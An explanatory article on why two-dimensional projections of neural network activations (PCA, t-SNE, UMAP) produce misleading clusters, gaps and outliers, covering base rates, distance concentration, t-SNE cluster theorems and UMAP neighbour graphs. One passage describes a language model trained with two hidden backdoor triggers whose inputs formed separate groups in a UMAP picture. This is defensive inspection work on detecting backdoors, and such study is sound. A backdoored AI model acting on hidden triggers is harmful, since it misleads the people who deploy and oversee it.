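# False anomaly reports from two-dimensional pictures of neural network activations

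## What do inspectors look at, and what is a false anomaly flag?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation for that input, which the next layer takes as its own input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each of its layers produces one activation per token. Training determines these numbers without anyone assigning each one a meaning, so researchers who want to know what a network has learned, or whether something in it has gone wrong, have to search large collections of activations for structure.

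One common way to search for anomalies is to have software plot each activation as a dot on a plane. A person then looks for anything out of place, such as a separate clump, a gap or a dot far from all the others. These pictures have led to real discoveries, but they can also show clumps and gaps that don't exist in the activations. An inspector who knows only that something looks wrong has a hard time telling whether the anomaly is real.

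### Activations and projections

The dimension of an activation is the number of entries in it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two language models from the company DeepSeek, gives a dimension of 4,096 for the smaller model, which has 43 layers, and 7,168 for the larger one, which has 61. The model in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) also has a dimension of 4,096, and the three models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) range from 1,024 to 3,072. Recording just one activation per token and layer for a 1,000-token prompt in the smaller DeepSeek model produces 43,000 activations, or about 176 million numbers.

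Inspectors can't look at 4,096 axes at once, so they use a projection, which gives each activation a position on a plane. Three projection methods are the most common.

- PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which the activations vary most and plots each activation by its coordinates on two of them. It preserves as much of the total variance as a flat linear picture can hold.
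- The goal of t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is to keep neighbours together, so that activations close to each other in the original space end up close on the plane.
- UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each activation to its nearest neighbours and looks for a flat layout that respects the links. Its users often hope that it also keeps some of the large-scale arrangement.

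*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review, notes that low-dimensional maps typically lose information and distort the data.

People still read a lot into these pictures. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In 65% of them the authors compared clusters in the picture, and in 7% they interpreted outliers. Some authors used visible separation as an improvised statistical test, concluding that the data were separable if the groups looked apart. The sample excludes computer science, so it does not measure how often neural network researchers do the same.

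In an early example of projecting network activity, *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues applied t-SNE to the activations of 2,000 test images at a time. One of their networks classified photographs of house numbers, and in the picture of its last hidden layer each digit formed two clusters instead of the expected one. The researchers looked at the images behind the dots and found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. They then reduced all images to edges, which removed this difference, and repeated the experiment. The double clusters disappeared, and a simpler network that they also tested classified 1,030 more of the roughly 26,000 test images correctly than before.

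Researchers now make such pictures of language models too. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) used PCA and UMAP on two older models, GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. They fed the models passages from old books and recorded activations at six points in every block. In every run, the pictures separated the outputs of the attention components, which carry information between tokens, from the outputs of the components that process each token by itself. Some of the UMAP pictures of LLaMa also contained a few dots so far from the rest that nearly all the others were squeezed into a small clump. The researchers had much more trouble with these distant dots than with the separation.

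### Three ways for a flag to be false

An anomaly flag is an inspector's report that some inputs or activations look abnormal, without an explanation of the cause. For example, an inspector might report that the dots in one corner of a picture look wrong. Saying that the prompts behind those dots contain a string that switches the model to a different behaviour would be a testable hypothesis about the cause, not a flag. A flag is false when nothing in the network or its inputs is abnormal.

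Flags can also be correct. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a language model trained to have two backdoors, hidden triggers that each set off a particular response. In a UMAP picture, the inputs with each trigger formed a separate group, apart from the normal inputs. The researchers made this picture from a measure of how similarly inputs engage the model, not from the activations themselves. An inspector who flagged the two groups as anomalous would have been right, even without knowing what set them apart.

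The trouble is that an island can have several other origins.

**The projection created the pattern.** Spurious structure is a cluster, gap or outlier in the picture that has no counterpart of similar strength in the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) gives an example in which t-SNE draws two distinct clusters from points that are all nearly the same distance apart. An inspector would see two kinds of input that are barely distinct in the data.

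A false flag can arise by chance. Suppose an inspector has an equal number of prompts on each of four topics and sees three isolated dots, all from the same topic. If isolation is unrelated to topic, the probability of this is about 1 in 16. An inspector who looks at one picture for each of 43 layers, each with three isolated dots, should therefore expect to see it between two and three times. The dots may well be far from the others in the original data too, but their apparent link with the topic is due to chance and would probably disappear with a fresh set of prompts.

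**The pattern is real but ordinary.** Token position can produce such a pattern. Ning and colleagues measured the length of LLaMa's activations (their distance from the origin) and found a huge spike at the first token of a sequence. Almost any token in the vocabulary produces the spike if it comes first. Earlier researchers had described the effect and suggested a function for it, so it is part of how the model normally works. In a projection based on ordinary distances, these few activations can dominate the picture, and someone new to the model would very likely flag them.

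The format of a prompt can have a similar effect. *False Sense of Security* (2025) contains PCA pictures for three models in which malicious prompts cluster together with cleaned versions that have the same structure but harmless content. A viewer who had seen only the malicious prompts next to everyday ones could easily have mistaken a difference in format for a sign of harmful intent. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) contains pictures of true and false statements in three models, and in some of the Qwen2.5-7B pictures the visible separation reflects wording rather than truthfulness. If inspectors record only the activation of each prompt's last token, a longer prompt means a later position, so prompt length can affect a picture in the same way as token position.

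These three problems have different remedies. A perfect projection method would remove spurious structure but not the other two problems. More data would remove most coincidences but make the first-token group more distinct. The line between ordinary and abnormal is also not always clear. The light and dark digits of Rauber and colleagues were legitimate images, and the network had no fault in the usual sense, yet removing the difference between them improved its accuracy. Whether a flag on those clusters would have been false depends on what the inspector was supposed to be looking for.

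### Why an unexplained impression has no independent check

An explanation of a picture can be tested with evidence from outside it. If the double clusters come from the contrast between digit and background, removing that contrast should merge them, and it did. If the clusters had stayed apart, the researchers would have known the explanation was wrong.

An inspector without an explanation cannot do this, because they have no particular input to alter and no particular result to expect. Looking at the same picture again adds no evidence. Showing it to a colleague doesn't either, because two people who see the same clump will agree about it whether or not the activations contain it. The inspector's confidence isn't evidence if it comes from how striking the clump looks.

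The distant dots in the LLaMa pictures show how hard it can be to find the cause of an apparent anomaly. Ning and colleagues checked 15 of their 64 text samples by hand for one particular UMAP picture and found such dots in two. One sample had a single outlier among 90,068 activations, from a full stop in a pancake recipe. The other had 137, all from one layer and nearly all from a vertical bar of the kind used to draw tables. Other occurrences of the same tokens were not outliers. The researchers ruled out unusually long activations because they had set UMAP to compare only directions. They also ruled out activations of almost zero length, whose direction would be meaningless, because the shortest had a length of 0.87, against a median of 5.73. They spent a day changing UMAP's settings but could not remove the problem entirely. They left open whether the activations really point in unusual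 directions or UMAP was poorly configured.

The full stop and one of the vertical bars lay almost on top of each other in the picture, so a viewer would have reported them as one group. But when the researchers compared the original vectors, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.08. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the vertical bars had values of around 0.9 among themselves. The apparent group therefore combined activations with very little in common.

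### How many flags are true

A flag without an explanation may still be useful if such flags are right often enough. How often they are right depends on three rates. The hit rate is the share of abnormal inputs that the inspector flags, the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the inspector flags, and the base rate is the share of all inputs that are abnormal.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are abnormal, a base rate of 0.1%. An inspector catches 8 of the 10, a hit rate of 80%, and also flags 2% of the 9,990 ordinary inputs, which adds about 200 false flags. Only 8 of the roughly 208 flags, slightly under 4%, are true, even though most people would call an inspector with an 80% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate quite good.

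With hit rate h, false alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of flags that are true is hb / (hb + f(1 − b)). When abnormal inputs are rare, a higher hit rate barely raises this share. Even if an inspector caught all 10 abnormal inputs, fewer than 5% of the flags would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would leave about 20 false flags and raise the share of true ones to 29%. A tenfold higher base rate, with 100 abnormal inputs among the 10,000, would also give about 29%. A flag from the same inspector looking at the same picture can therefore deserve much more trust if someone already had reason to suspect the inputs.

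The rates in this example are assumptions. Experiments would have to measure how often people report patterns that are not there. But part of the risk of false alarms comes from geometry and exists before anyone looks at a picture.

### Distances in thousands of dimensions

In a space with very many dimensions, the distances between random points become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration. For example, suppose the coordinates of two vectors, m in each, are all drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The difference between two matching coordinates has variance 2. The squared distance is the sum of the m squared differences, so it has a mean of 2m and a standard deviation of √(8m). For m = 4,096, these are 8,192 and about 181, so the distance itself is about 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.

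In three dimensions the same calculation gives an average distance of about 2.3, again with a standard deviation of about 1. The absolute spread is nearly the same in both cases, but it is more than 40% of the typical distance in three dimensions and only about 1% in the higher-dimensional case. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates an intermediate case with 10,000 simulated distances in 300 dimensions. Most are around 25, and none is below 20.

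This makes the idea of a neighbour less meaningful. Among 10,000 random points in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest to any given point would typically be about 87 away and the farthest about 94. As Nielsen and colleagues point out, a little noise is likely to change which point is nearest. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) draws the same conclusion for similarity search, where differences between near and far items matter less as the dimension grows.

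The 1% figure is for independent Gaussian noise, but the coordinates of real activations depend on one another. If a set of activations effectively varied in only 20 independent directions, the spread would be around 16% of the typical distance, and neighbours would be much more informative. Nielsen and colleagues tested five language models and did not find concentration in every comparison they made. The effective number of directions, known as the intrinsic dimension, is also hard to estimate. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) showed that the common estimators give values far too low when the true value is high, and that changes in their estimates from layer to layer do not follow changes in the true value. How close a particular layer comes to 1% therefore has to be measured from that layer's own distances.

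When distances concentrate, no two-dimensional picture can preserve them. At most three points can be equally far apart on a plane, compared with 4,097 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Any method that puts thousands of nearly equidistant activations on a plane must therefore place some pairs much closer together than others, even though the original distances give almost no basis for choosing which pairs.

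## How do t-SNE and UMAP create clusters and gaps?

t-SNE and UMAP first convert the distances between activations into weights, which are large for close neighbours and almost zero for all other pairs. They then move dots around the plane until neighbours with large weights lie close together. Apart from the choice of starting positions, this second stage uses only the weights, so it cannot recover distances that the weights leave out. Some artifacts come from this loss of information and others from the way the dots move.

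### How t-SNE turns distances into weights

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. For an activation xᵢ, the method gives every other activation xⱼ the share

P(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the two and the sum runs over all activations except xᵢ. The shares add up to 1, and the scale σᵢ controls how quickly they fall with distance.

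Users choose a perplexity ρ, and t-SNE adjusts σᵢ for each activation until the entropy of its shares equals log₂ ρ. Entropy is higher when the shares are more even. Equal shares for 30 neighbours and zero for all other activations would give a perplexity of exactly 30. t-SNE then combines the two shares of each pair into one weight, Pᵢⱼ = (P(j|i) + P(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of activations.

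Suppose three activations lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from another activation, and 2σ² = 1. The exponentials are about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.02. Dividing each by their total of 0.52 gives shares of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The perplexity is just over 2 because the two nearest activations account for nearly all of the total.

The shares don't depend on the overall scale of the data. If all distances double, every σᵢ doubles too and the shares stay the same. Differences in density also disappear, because σᵢ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) applied t-SNE to two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and the two looked about the same size in the resulting pictures.

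t-SNE preserves almost no information about large distances. In the example above, a fourth activation at a distance of 5 would have an exponential of about 10⁻¹¹, and one at a distance of 10 about 10⁻⁴⁴, so both would get a share of practically zero. Wattenberg and colleagues also tried three clusters of 50 points, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another pair. A perplexity of 50 reproduced this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equidistant. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried reproduced it well.

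### How t-SNE arranges the dots

On the plane, t-SNE measures the similarity of two dots yᵢ and yⱼ as

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of different dots. The numerator comes from Student's t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". It falls off with distance much more slowly than the exponential in the first stage, and this widens gaps. With 2σ² = 1, the exponential drops from 1/2 to 1/100 when the original distance grows by a factor of 2.6. The same drop on the plane takes a factor of almost 10. These figures ignore the denominators, but they show why t-SNE draws moderately distant activations disproportionately far apart. The purpose of the slow fall-off is to prevent crowding, because a plane has far less room for moderately distant neighbours than the original space has.

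t-SNE then moves the dots in many small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of weights, the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ). In effect, each pair of dots attracts in proportion to Pᵢⱼ, and all dots repel one another. If Pᵢⱼ is almost zero, only the repulsion remains. Its strength depends on where the dots currently are in the picture, so it is the same for activations that were originally far apart and for those that were extremely far apart.

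The first steps of t-SNE use early exaggeration, which multiplies every Pᵢⱼ by a constant. The constant was 4 in the original method and 12 in a later version, and it applies for the first 250 steps (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021, *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*). The stronger attraction pulls the dots into tight clumps with empty space between them, which makes later rearrangement easier. Cai and Ma proved in 2022 that, in the limit of large datasets, this phase is equivalent to spectral clustering, an algorithm for dividing data into groups. Stopping a run too early can produce strange shapes. When Wattenberg and colleagues stopped t-SNE after 10 to 120 steps, two round clusters looked like lines or even single points.

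### How UMAP links and separates neighbours

McInnes, Healy and Melville presented the other method in *UMAP* (2018). UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each activation, where the user chooses k. If δᵢ is the distance from activation i to its nearest neighbour, a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

exp(−(d − δᵢ) / σᵢ).

UMAP sets σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. For three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, subtracting the smallest distance leaves 0, 1 and 3, which gives weights of about 1, 0.48 and 0.11.

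UMAP always gives an activation's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. Activations beyond the k nearest get no weight, so the graph contains even less information about large distances than t-SNE's weights do. The weight from one activation to another can differ from the weight in the opposite direction, and UMAP combines the two weights, a and b, as a + b − ab. If one weight is 0.48 and the other is 0, the link still has a strength of 0.48.

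In the second stage, linked dots attract each other in proportion to the strength of their link. Each time UMAP pulls on a link, it also pushes one of the two dots away from a small random sample of other dots. It treats all dots in the sample as unlinked, without checking. The forces reduce a cross-entropy,

Σ [w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))],

where w is the strength of a link and v is the matching similarity on the plane. The first term is large when linked dots are far apart, and the second when unlinked dots are close together. Users also set how close nearest neighbours should be in the picture. The tightness of a UMAP clump is therefore partly a setting.

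Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization Is Critical for Preserving Global Data Structure in Both t-SNE and UMAP*, compared pictures of the same cells made with both methods. UMAP's clusters were denser and had more white space between them. They noted that t-SNE produces pictures very similar to UMAP's if the attraction between points stays exaggerated by a constant factor. Changing the balance of forces in the software can therefore widen a gap even when the data stay the same.

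### Why adding a constant changes nothing

Suppose the squared distances in the t-SNE example are 101, 102 and 104 instead of 1, 2 and 4. Each exponential is now smaller by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, and so is their total, so the shares are still about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

The same happens with any constant C, because

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The first factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The entropy of the shares therefore doesn't change, so the same perplexity gives the same σ. All weights are then identical, and t-SNE produces the same picture from the same starting positions.

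However, in the first set of distances, the farthest of the three activations is twice as far away as the nearest (2 against 1), while in the second it is only 1.5% farther away (10.20 against 10.05).

We can construct such data by giving each activation its own new axis and moving it √(C/2) along that axis. Any two activations then differ by √(C/2) on each of two new axes, which adds exactly C to their squared distance. Bergam and colleagues prove that n points with distances enlarged in this way always fit into n − 1 dimensions. Independent noise in thousands of coordinates has almost the same effect because of distance concentration.

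UMAP has a similar property. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so adding a constant to the plain distances doesn't change its weights. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 0, 1 and 3, and so do distances of 101, 102 and 104. Adding a constant to the squared distances does change the weights somewhat.

### What the cluster theorems prove

Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score to measure how distinct clusters are. For each point, a is its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the score S(X) of a dataset X is the average over all points. S(X) is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they are barely separated.

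For example, if two clusters have a squared distance of 1 between any two points in the same cluster and 3 between points in different clusters, the silhouette score is (√3 − 1)/√3, or about 0.42. Adding 100 to all squared distances lowers the score to about 0.01, but t-SNE computes the same similarities between points for both datasets.

Theorem 3 makes this general. Let t-SNE_ρ(X) be the set of all layouts in which the forces balance, so that a run could end there. For any dataset X with clusters of at least two points and a well-defined score, and for any ε between 0 and 1, there is a dataset X_ε with

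S(X_ε) = ε · S(X) and t-SNE_ρ(X) = t-SNE_ρ(X_ε) for every perplexity ρ.

For any clustered dataset, there is another dataset with arbitrarily weak clusters for which t-SNE can produce exactly the same pictures, whatever perplexity is chosen.

Corollary 4 applies this to a picture with perfect clusters. For two clusters of equal size, there is a layout Y with S(Y) = 1 and, for every ε between 0 and 1, a dataset X_ε with S(X_ε) = ε such that Y belongs to t-SNE_ρ(X_ε). Y is also the best possible layout for each of these datasets. A picture with the maximum visible separation can therefore come from data with a score of 0.9 or 0.001.

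The other two results concern data in which all points are almost equally far apart. Let Δ_ε be the set of n-point datasets whose squared distances all lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and let Im(t-SNE_ρ,ₙ) be the set of all layouts that t-SNE could produce from any n points. Lemma 6 states that, for every ε > 0,

Im(t-SNE_ρ,ₙ) = t-SNE_ρ(Δ_ε).

Any picture t-SNE can draw could have come from nearly equidistant points. Shrinking a dataset until all its distances are tiny doesn't change t-SNE's output, and neither does then adding the same constant to every squared distance. Together, these two steps make the points nearly equidistant.

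It follows directly (Theorem 5) that for any two possible layouts Y and Y′ and any ε > 0, there are datasets X and X′ whose corresponding squared distances have a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with Y in t-SNE_ρ(X) and Y′ in t-SNE_ρ(X′). Almost identical datasets can therefore produce any two possible layouts, such as one with five clusters and one with none.

The theorems establish what is possible but do not measure how often it happens with real activations. An impostor's clusters are still real, because adding a constant preserves the order of distances and therefore every point's nearest neighbours. An inspector would be right to report that the impostor contains two groups, but wrong to report that they are far apart.

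### Impostors in practice

Bergam and colleagues build an impostor dataset by scaling down the table of squared distances between all points, adding 1 to every entry for two different points, and reconstructing coordinates from the result. They did this with a dataset of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. The t-SNE pictures of the real cells and the impostor were almost indistinguishable, even though their distance tables showed much weaker separation between the impostor's clusters.

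A demonstration of Theorem 5 started with 200 points that were all exactly the same distance apart and changed the distances by no more than 1%. t-SNE produced very different pictures depending on the changes. Distances between points drawn from independent Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions vary by about this much, but the changes in the demonstration were chosen to produce particular pictures. Random variations would be very unlikely to have the same effect.

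Switching to UMAP gives little protection. The clusters of the blood cells and the impostor also looked much the same in UMAP pictures, although their positions changed. UMAP was extremely unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. Bergam and colleagues describe these experiments on a few datasets as preliminary, and they have no theorems about UMAP.

Many users reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. This breaks the exact invariance, presumably because the added constant spreads the points over many directions and PCA keeps only some of them. To test how much PCA helps, the researchers sampled 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions and made a series of impostors. Even after PCA, they found datasets with similar pictures and very different silhouette scores.

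### When the invariance helps

t-SNE's insensitivity to a constant added to all squared distances can also be useful. Suppose two groups of activations differ clearly in a few coordinates, while thousands of other coordinates contain independent noise. The noise adds almost the same amount to all squared distances, so the groups look weak by any distance-based measure. t-SNE ignores most of this addition and still shows the groups. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension grew, but the t-SNE picture hardly changed. They concede that this invariance may be a useful noise filter.

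Arora, Hu and Kothari proved in 2018 that t-SNE correctly displays roughly spherical clusters that are sufficiently well separated, and Linderman and Steinerberger proved a similar result in 2019. Both results assume that the data have clusters. An inspector who sees clusters in the picture can't use these theorems to conclude that the data have clusters too.

The guarantees also require very clear separation. In the version by Arora and colleagues, squared distances between clusters must be at least 1 + γ log N times as large as typical ones within clusters, where N is the number of points and γ also limits how much the distances within a cluster may vary. For 10,000 points and γ = 1, that is a factor of about 10. Yang and colleagues checked seven datasets with known clusters, and none met this condition for any γ they tried. They also found five datasets whose neighbour weights contained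 clear groups that t-SNE failed to show, so a picture without clusters does not prove that the data have none. One of the five had 58,000 measurements in seven classes, and t-SNE drew it as a single diamond full of small fragments.

### Clumps in pure noise

Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which contains no clusters. t-SNE produced pronounced clumps at a perplexity of 2 and a fairly even cloud at a perplexity of 30. They consider the second picture faithful in one respect, because points from such a distribution lie almost evenly over the surface of a sphere.

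The clumps form because every point has a nearest neighbour, even in noise. At a perplexity of 2, almost all of a point's weight goes to two or three others. Small sets of points that happen to be neighbours attract one another strongly and hardly attract the rest. Higher perplexities spread the weight over more neighbours, so these accidental sets overlap and merge.

In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) held all dots but one in place and calculated how well each position on the plane would suit the remaining dot. At low perplexity, they found many separate positions that were better than everything immediately around them. Dots get stuck in these positions and form small clumps in arbitrary places.

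They turned this into a singularity score, which measures how far a dot would move if its original data point changed by a tiny amount. At low perplexity, high scores appear all over the picture. As perplexity increases, the highest scores drop rapidly and then level off, and the researchers recommend a perplexity at or above the point where the scores level off. For data from 421 mouse stem cells, their method selected a perplexity of 25, while one version of a competing method selected 3, which left many false clumps. However, very high perplexities can merge real clusters.

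Van der Maaten and Hinton described perplexities from 5 to 50 as typical, and an inspector who stays within that range will rarely see clumps as extreme as those at perplexity 2. Someone who keeps changing the setting until something interesting appears may well end up using a perplexity that low.

### Where the dots start

Both methods improve a layout in small steps, so the result depends on where the dots start. Kobak and Linderman sampled 7,000 points from a circle with a little noise. When the dots started at random positions, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both methods recovered the circle when the starting positions came from a rough map of the whole dataset. This map came from PCA for t-SNE and was a spectral layout, calculated from the entire neighbour graph, for UMAP.

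They then repeated a comparison on three collections of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. For each collection, the first column of results below shows the correlation between original distances and distances in the picture. The second shows the correlation between dot positions in pictures of the full data and in pictures of random subsets.

| Method and starting positions | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
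|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, spectral | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

How well large-scale structure was preserved depended far more on the starting positions of the points than on the choice between t-SNE and UMAP. An earlier study had reported that UMAP preserved this structure better, but it had used a spectral initialization for UMAP and a random one for t-SNE.

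Other researchers also found that the starting layout affects the large-scale arrangement. *ActUp* (2023) tested both methods on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet of points rolled up in three dimensions, and neither could unroll it without a spectral start. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) reports that tuning UMAP's other settings could not make up for a random start, and attributes this to UMAP's focus on nearby points. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation: the later steps adjust one link at a time and cannot recover a large-scale arrangement missing at the start.

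An inspector should distrust the relative positions of clusters in any picture with a random start, and any tear that moves or disappears in another run. A tear that appears in every run is harder to judge, because runs with a PCA or spectral start all begin from nearly the same layout and can easily repeat the same mistake. Even with these starts, distances in the picture had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the original distances in the third collection of cells.

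### Gaps in continuous data

Better starting positions do not prevent every false gap. Liu and colleagues sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian distributions and ran t-SNE on them. At a perplexity of 50, t-SNE separated the overlapping groups into two distinct clusters. The data were already two-dimensional, so a lack of room could not have caused the separation.

The researchers then added a point and moved it in a straight line from one centre to the other, keeping the other dots fixed. Its dot moved gradually at first, but between 47% and 48% of the way it jumped from one cluster to the other, even though the point itself had moved continuously. No point along the line could have a dot in the middle of the gap.

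The reason is that attraction in t-SNE weakens over long distances on the plane. Suppose a dot lies exactly between two distant clusters and its weights to both are equal. If it moves slightly towards one of them, that cluster's pull gets stronger and the other's gets weaker, so the dot keeps going. Liu and colleagues proved this for two equal clusters centred at θ and −θ in the picture. Near the midpoint, the force on a dot at position y is approximately

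(y∥ − y⊥ + εθ) / ‖θ‖²,

where y∥ is the part of y along the line between the clusters, y⊥ is the part at right angles to it, and ε is a small difference between the point's similarity to one cluster and to the other. The first term pushes the dot away from the middle, towards one of the clusters. The second pulls it onto the line between them, and the third determines which cluster it ends up in if it starts at the midpoint. The proof assumes that the clusters are already far apart in the picture, so it explains why a gap stays empty and not how it first opens.

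t-SNE can also create gaps in data that has no clusters. In one test with 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, a continuous rolled-up sheet, t-SNE with a perplexity of 150 split the sheet into two pieces.

Liu and colleagues also looked at activations from ResNet-18, an image classification network, for photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For some photographs, the network gave substantial probability to more than one class. Many of these ambiguous photographs still appeared inside well-separated clusters in the t-SNE picture. A viewer would have concluded that the network distinguished the classes more sharply than it did.

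PCA cannot tear data like this, because it calculates every position with one continuous rule. For t-SNE and similar methods, the researchers propose a perturbation score. They shift an original data point by a moderate amount in each of six directions and record the greatest distance its dot moves. On the Swiss roll, the highest scores lay exactly along the tear. With several shortcuts, the calculation took about half a second per point on a laptop.

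The perturbation score relies on the assumption that changing one point hardly affects the other dots. This held in the researchers' own tests, where a single point changed the overall layout by about 3 to 7%. But when Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their average position, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE picture. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than any of their other neighbours, so t-SNE gives it much of the weight it assigns to each point's neighbours. A single added point affected UMAP less, though several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably. If a set of activations contains such a central point, a low perturbation score is poor evidence that a gap is real.

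## Is a point that stands apart in the picture unusual in the data?

t-SNE and UMAP keep so little information about large distances that twenty copies of an ordinary prompt can form an island, and an activation far from all the others can appear among many other points. An inspector looking for anomalies will usually notice isolated dots and small islands first, but these may not be unusual in the data.

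### Islands of near-copies

Suppose 20 of 10,000 prompts are almost identical, and UMAP uses 15 neighbours, the default given in the umap-learn documentation's *UMAP API Guide*. Each of the 20 is closer to the other 19 than to any other prompt, so its 15 nearest neighbours all come from that group. UMAP therefore creates no links from the 20 to the other 9,980 prompts.

The 20 can still be linked to outside points, because UMAP links two points if either is on the other's neighbour list. If some of the 20 are on another prompt's list, UMAP pulls them towards that prompt. In thousands of dimensions, however, a few points often appear on a great many lists while many points appear on none. If none of the 20 is on an outside prompt's list, UMAP doesn't pull them towards the rest of the picture.

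The distance between the island and the rest of the picture then doesn't show how far apart they are in the data. If all 20 activations moved together until they were a thousand times farther from the others, the distances within the group would stay the same, and so would its links and weights. No other prompt's list would change, because the 20 were never on it. UMAP would build the same graph and apply the same forces, and only the starting positions could differ.

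A group can only be cut off like this if it has more members than the number of neighbours UMAP is set to find. In a group of 10 near-copies, each would have only nine others to link to, so its remaining six links would go to prompts outside the group. Raising the number of neighbours to 30 would have a similar effect on the group of 20, because each member would then have 11 links to outside prompts. t-SNE at a perplexity of 30 also keeps a weak connection to the outside. Equal weights on 19 near-copies give a perplexity of only 19, so each activation must also give some weight to activations outside the group. If the other 9,980 are all about equally far away, that weight is only about 4% of the total.

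Near-copies are easy to produce by accident. A GPT-style language model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so if 20 prompts start with the same instructions, every token in those instructions yields 20 activations that are identical except for rounding errors. The copies don't have to be very close, as long as they are closer to one another than to anything else. The 137 distant dots in Ning and colleagues' LLaMa picture may be an example, since nearly all came from one table character and had similar activations. But near-copies can't explain the single distant full stop in their other sample.

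The evidence for this cause is mostly the arithmetic above. In a forum thread called *UMAP and "equal" objects*, a user complained about where UMAP had placed nearly identical samples, but that is only an anecdote. UMAP has an option for exact duplicates, and a test in Debian's copy of the code checks that repeated points share one position when the option is on. The option doesn't merge prompts that differ by a single word.

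### Pieces of the graph without links

Near-copies can split UMAP's graph into separate pieces. Dots in different pieces only repel each other, whatever caused the split. A pair with link strength w = 0 adds −log(1 − v) to UMAP's cross-entropy, where v is the pair's similarity on the plane. If v = 1/(1 + d²) for dots at distance d, this term is about 0.04 at a distance of 5, 0.01 at 10 and 0.0025 at 20. It keeps falling as the dots move apart, so no distance minimizes it. How far apart the pieces end up depends on where they started and when the software stopped.

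By default, every activation links to its 15 nearest neighbours, so a single point cannot be disconnected from the rest, though an island of at least 16 points can. Even an extreme outlier has a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour.

The umap-learn documentation's *Outlier detection using UMAP* describes a setting that replaces the default union rule with an intersection, which keeps a link only if both points list each other as neighbours. Outliers then stay disconnected, but the graph tends to break into many pieces and loses much of its large-scale structure. An ordinary activation can also become isolated if none of the points it lists as neighbours list it back. An inspector who chooses this setting should expect more isolated dots, including some that represent ordinary activations.

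In t-SNE, the weights between two groups never reach zero, but they can be small enough to have the same effect. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof by Weinkove (2024) that the relative distances in a t-SNE layout settle even if the layout expands forever. An island can therefore have a stable position in a long run even though its distance from the rest doesn't correspond to any distance in the data.

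### Dots that never reached their neighbours

A dot can also stand apart because the software stopped too early. In t-SNE, the pull between two neighbours at distance d on the plane is proportional to d/(1 + d²), which is 0.5 at a distance of 1, about 0.1 at 10 and 0.02 at 50. If a dot lands on the wrong side of the picture early in a run, its neighbours pull on it only weakly, and the dots in between repel it.

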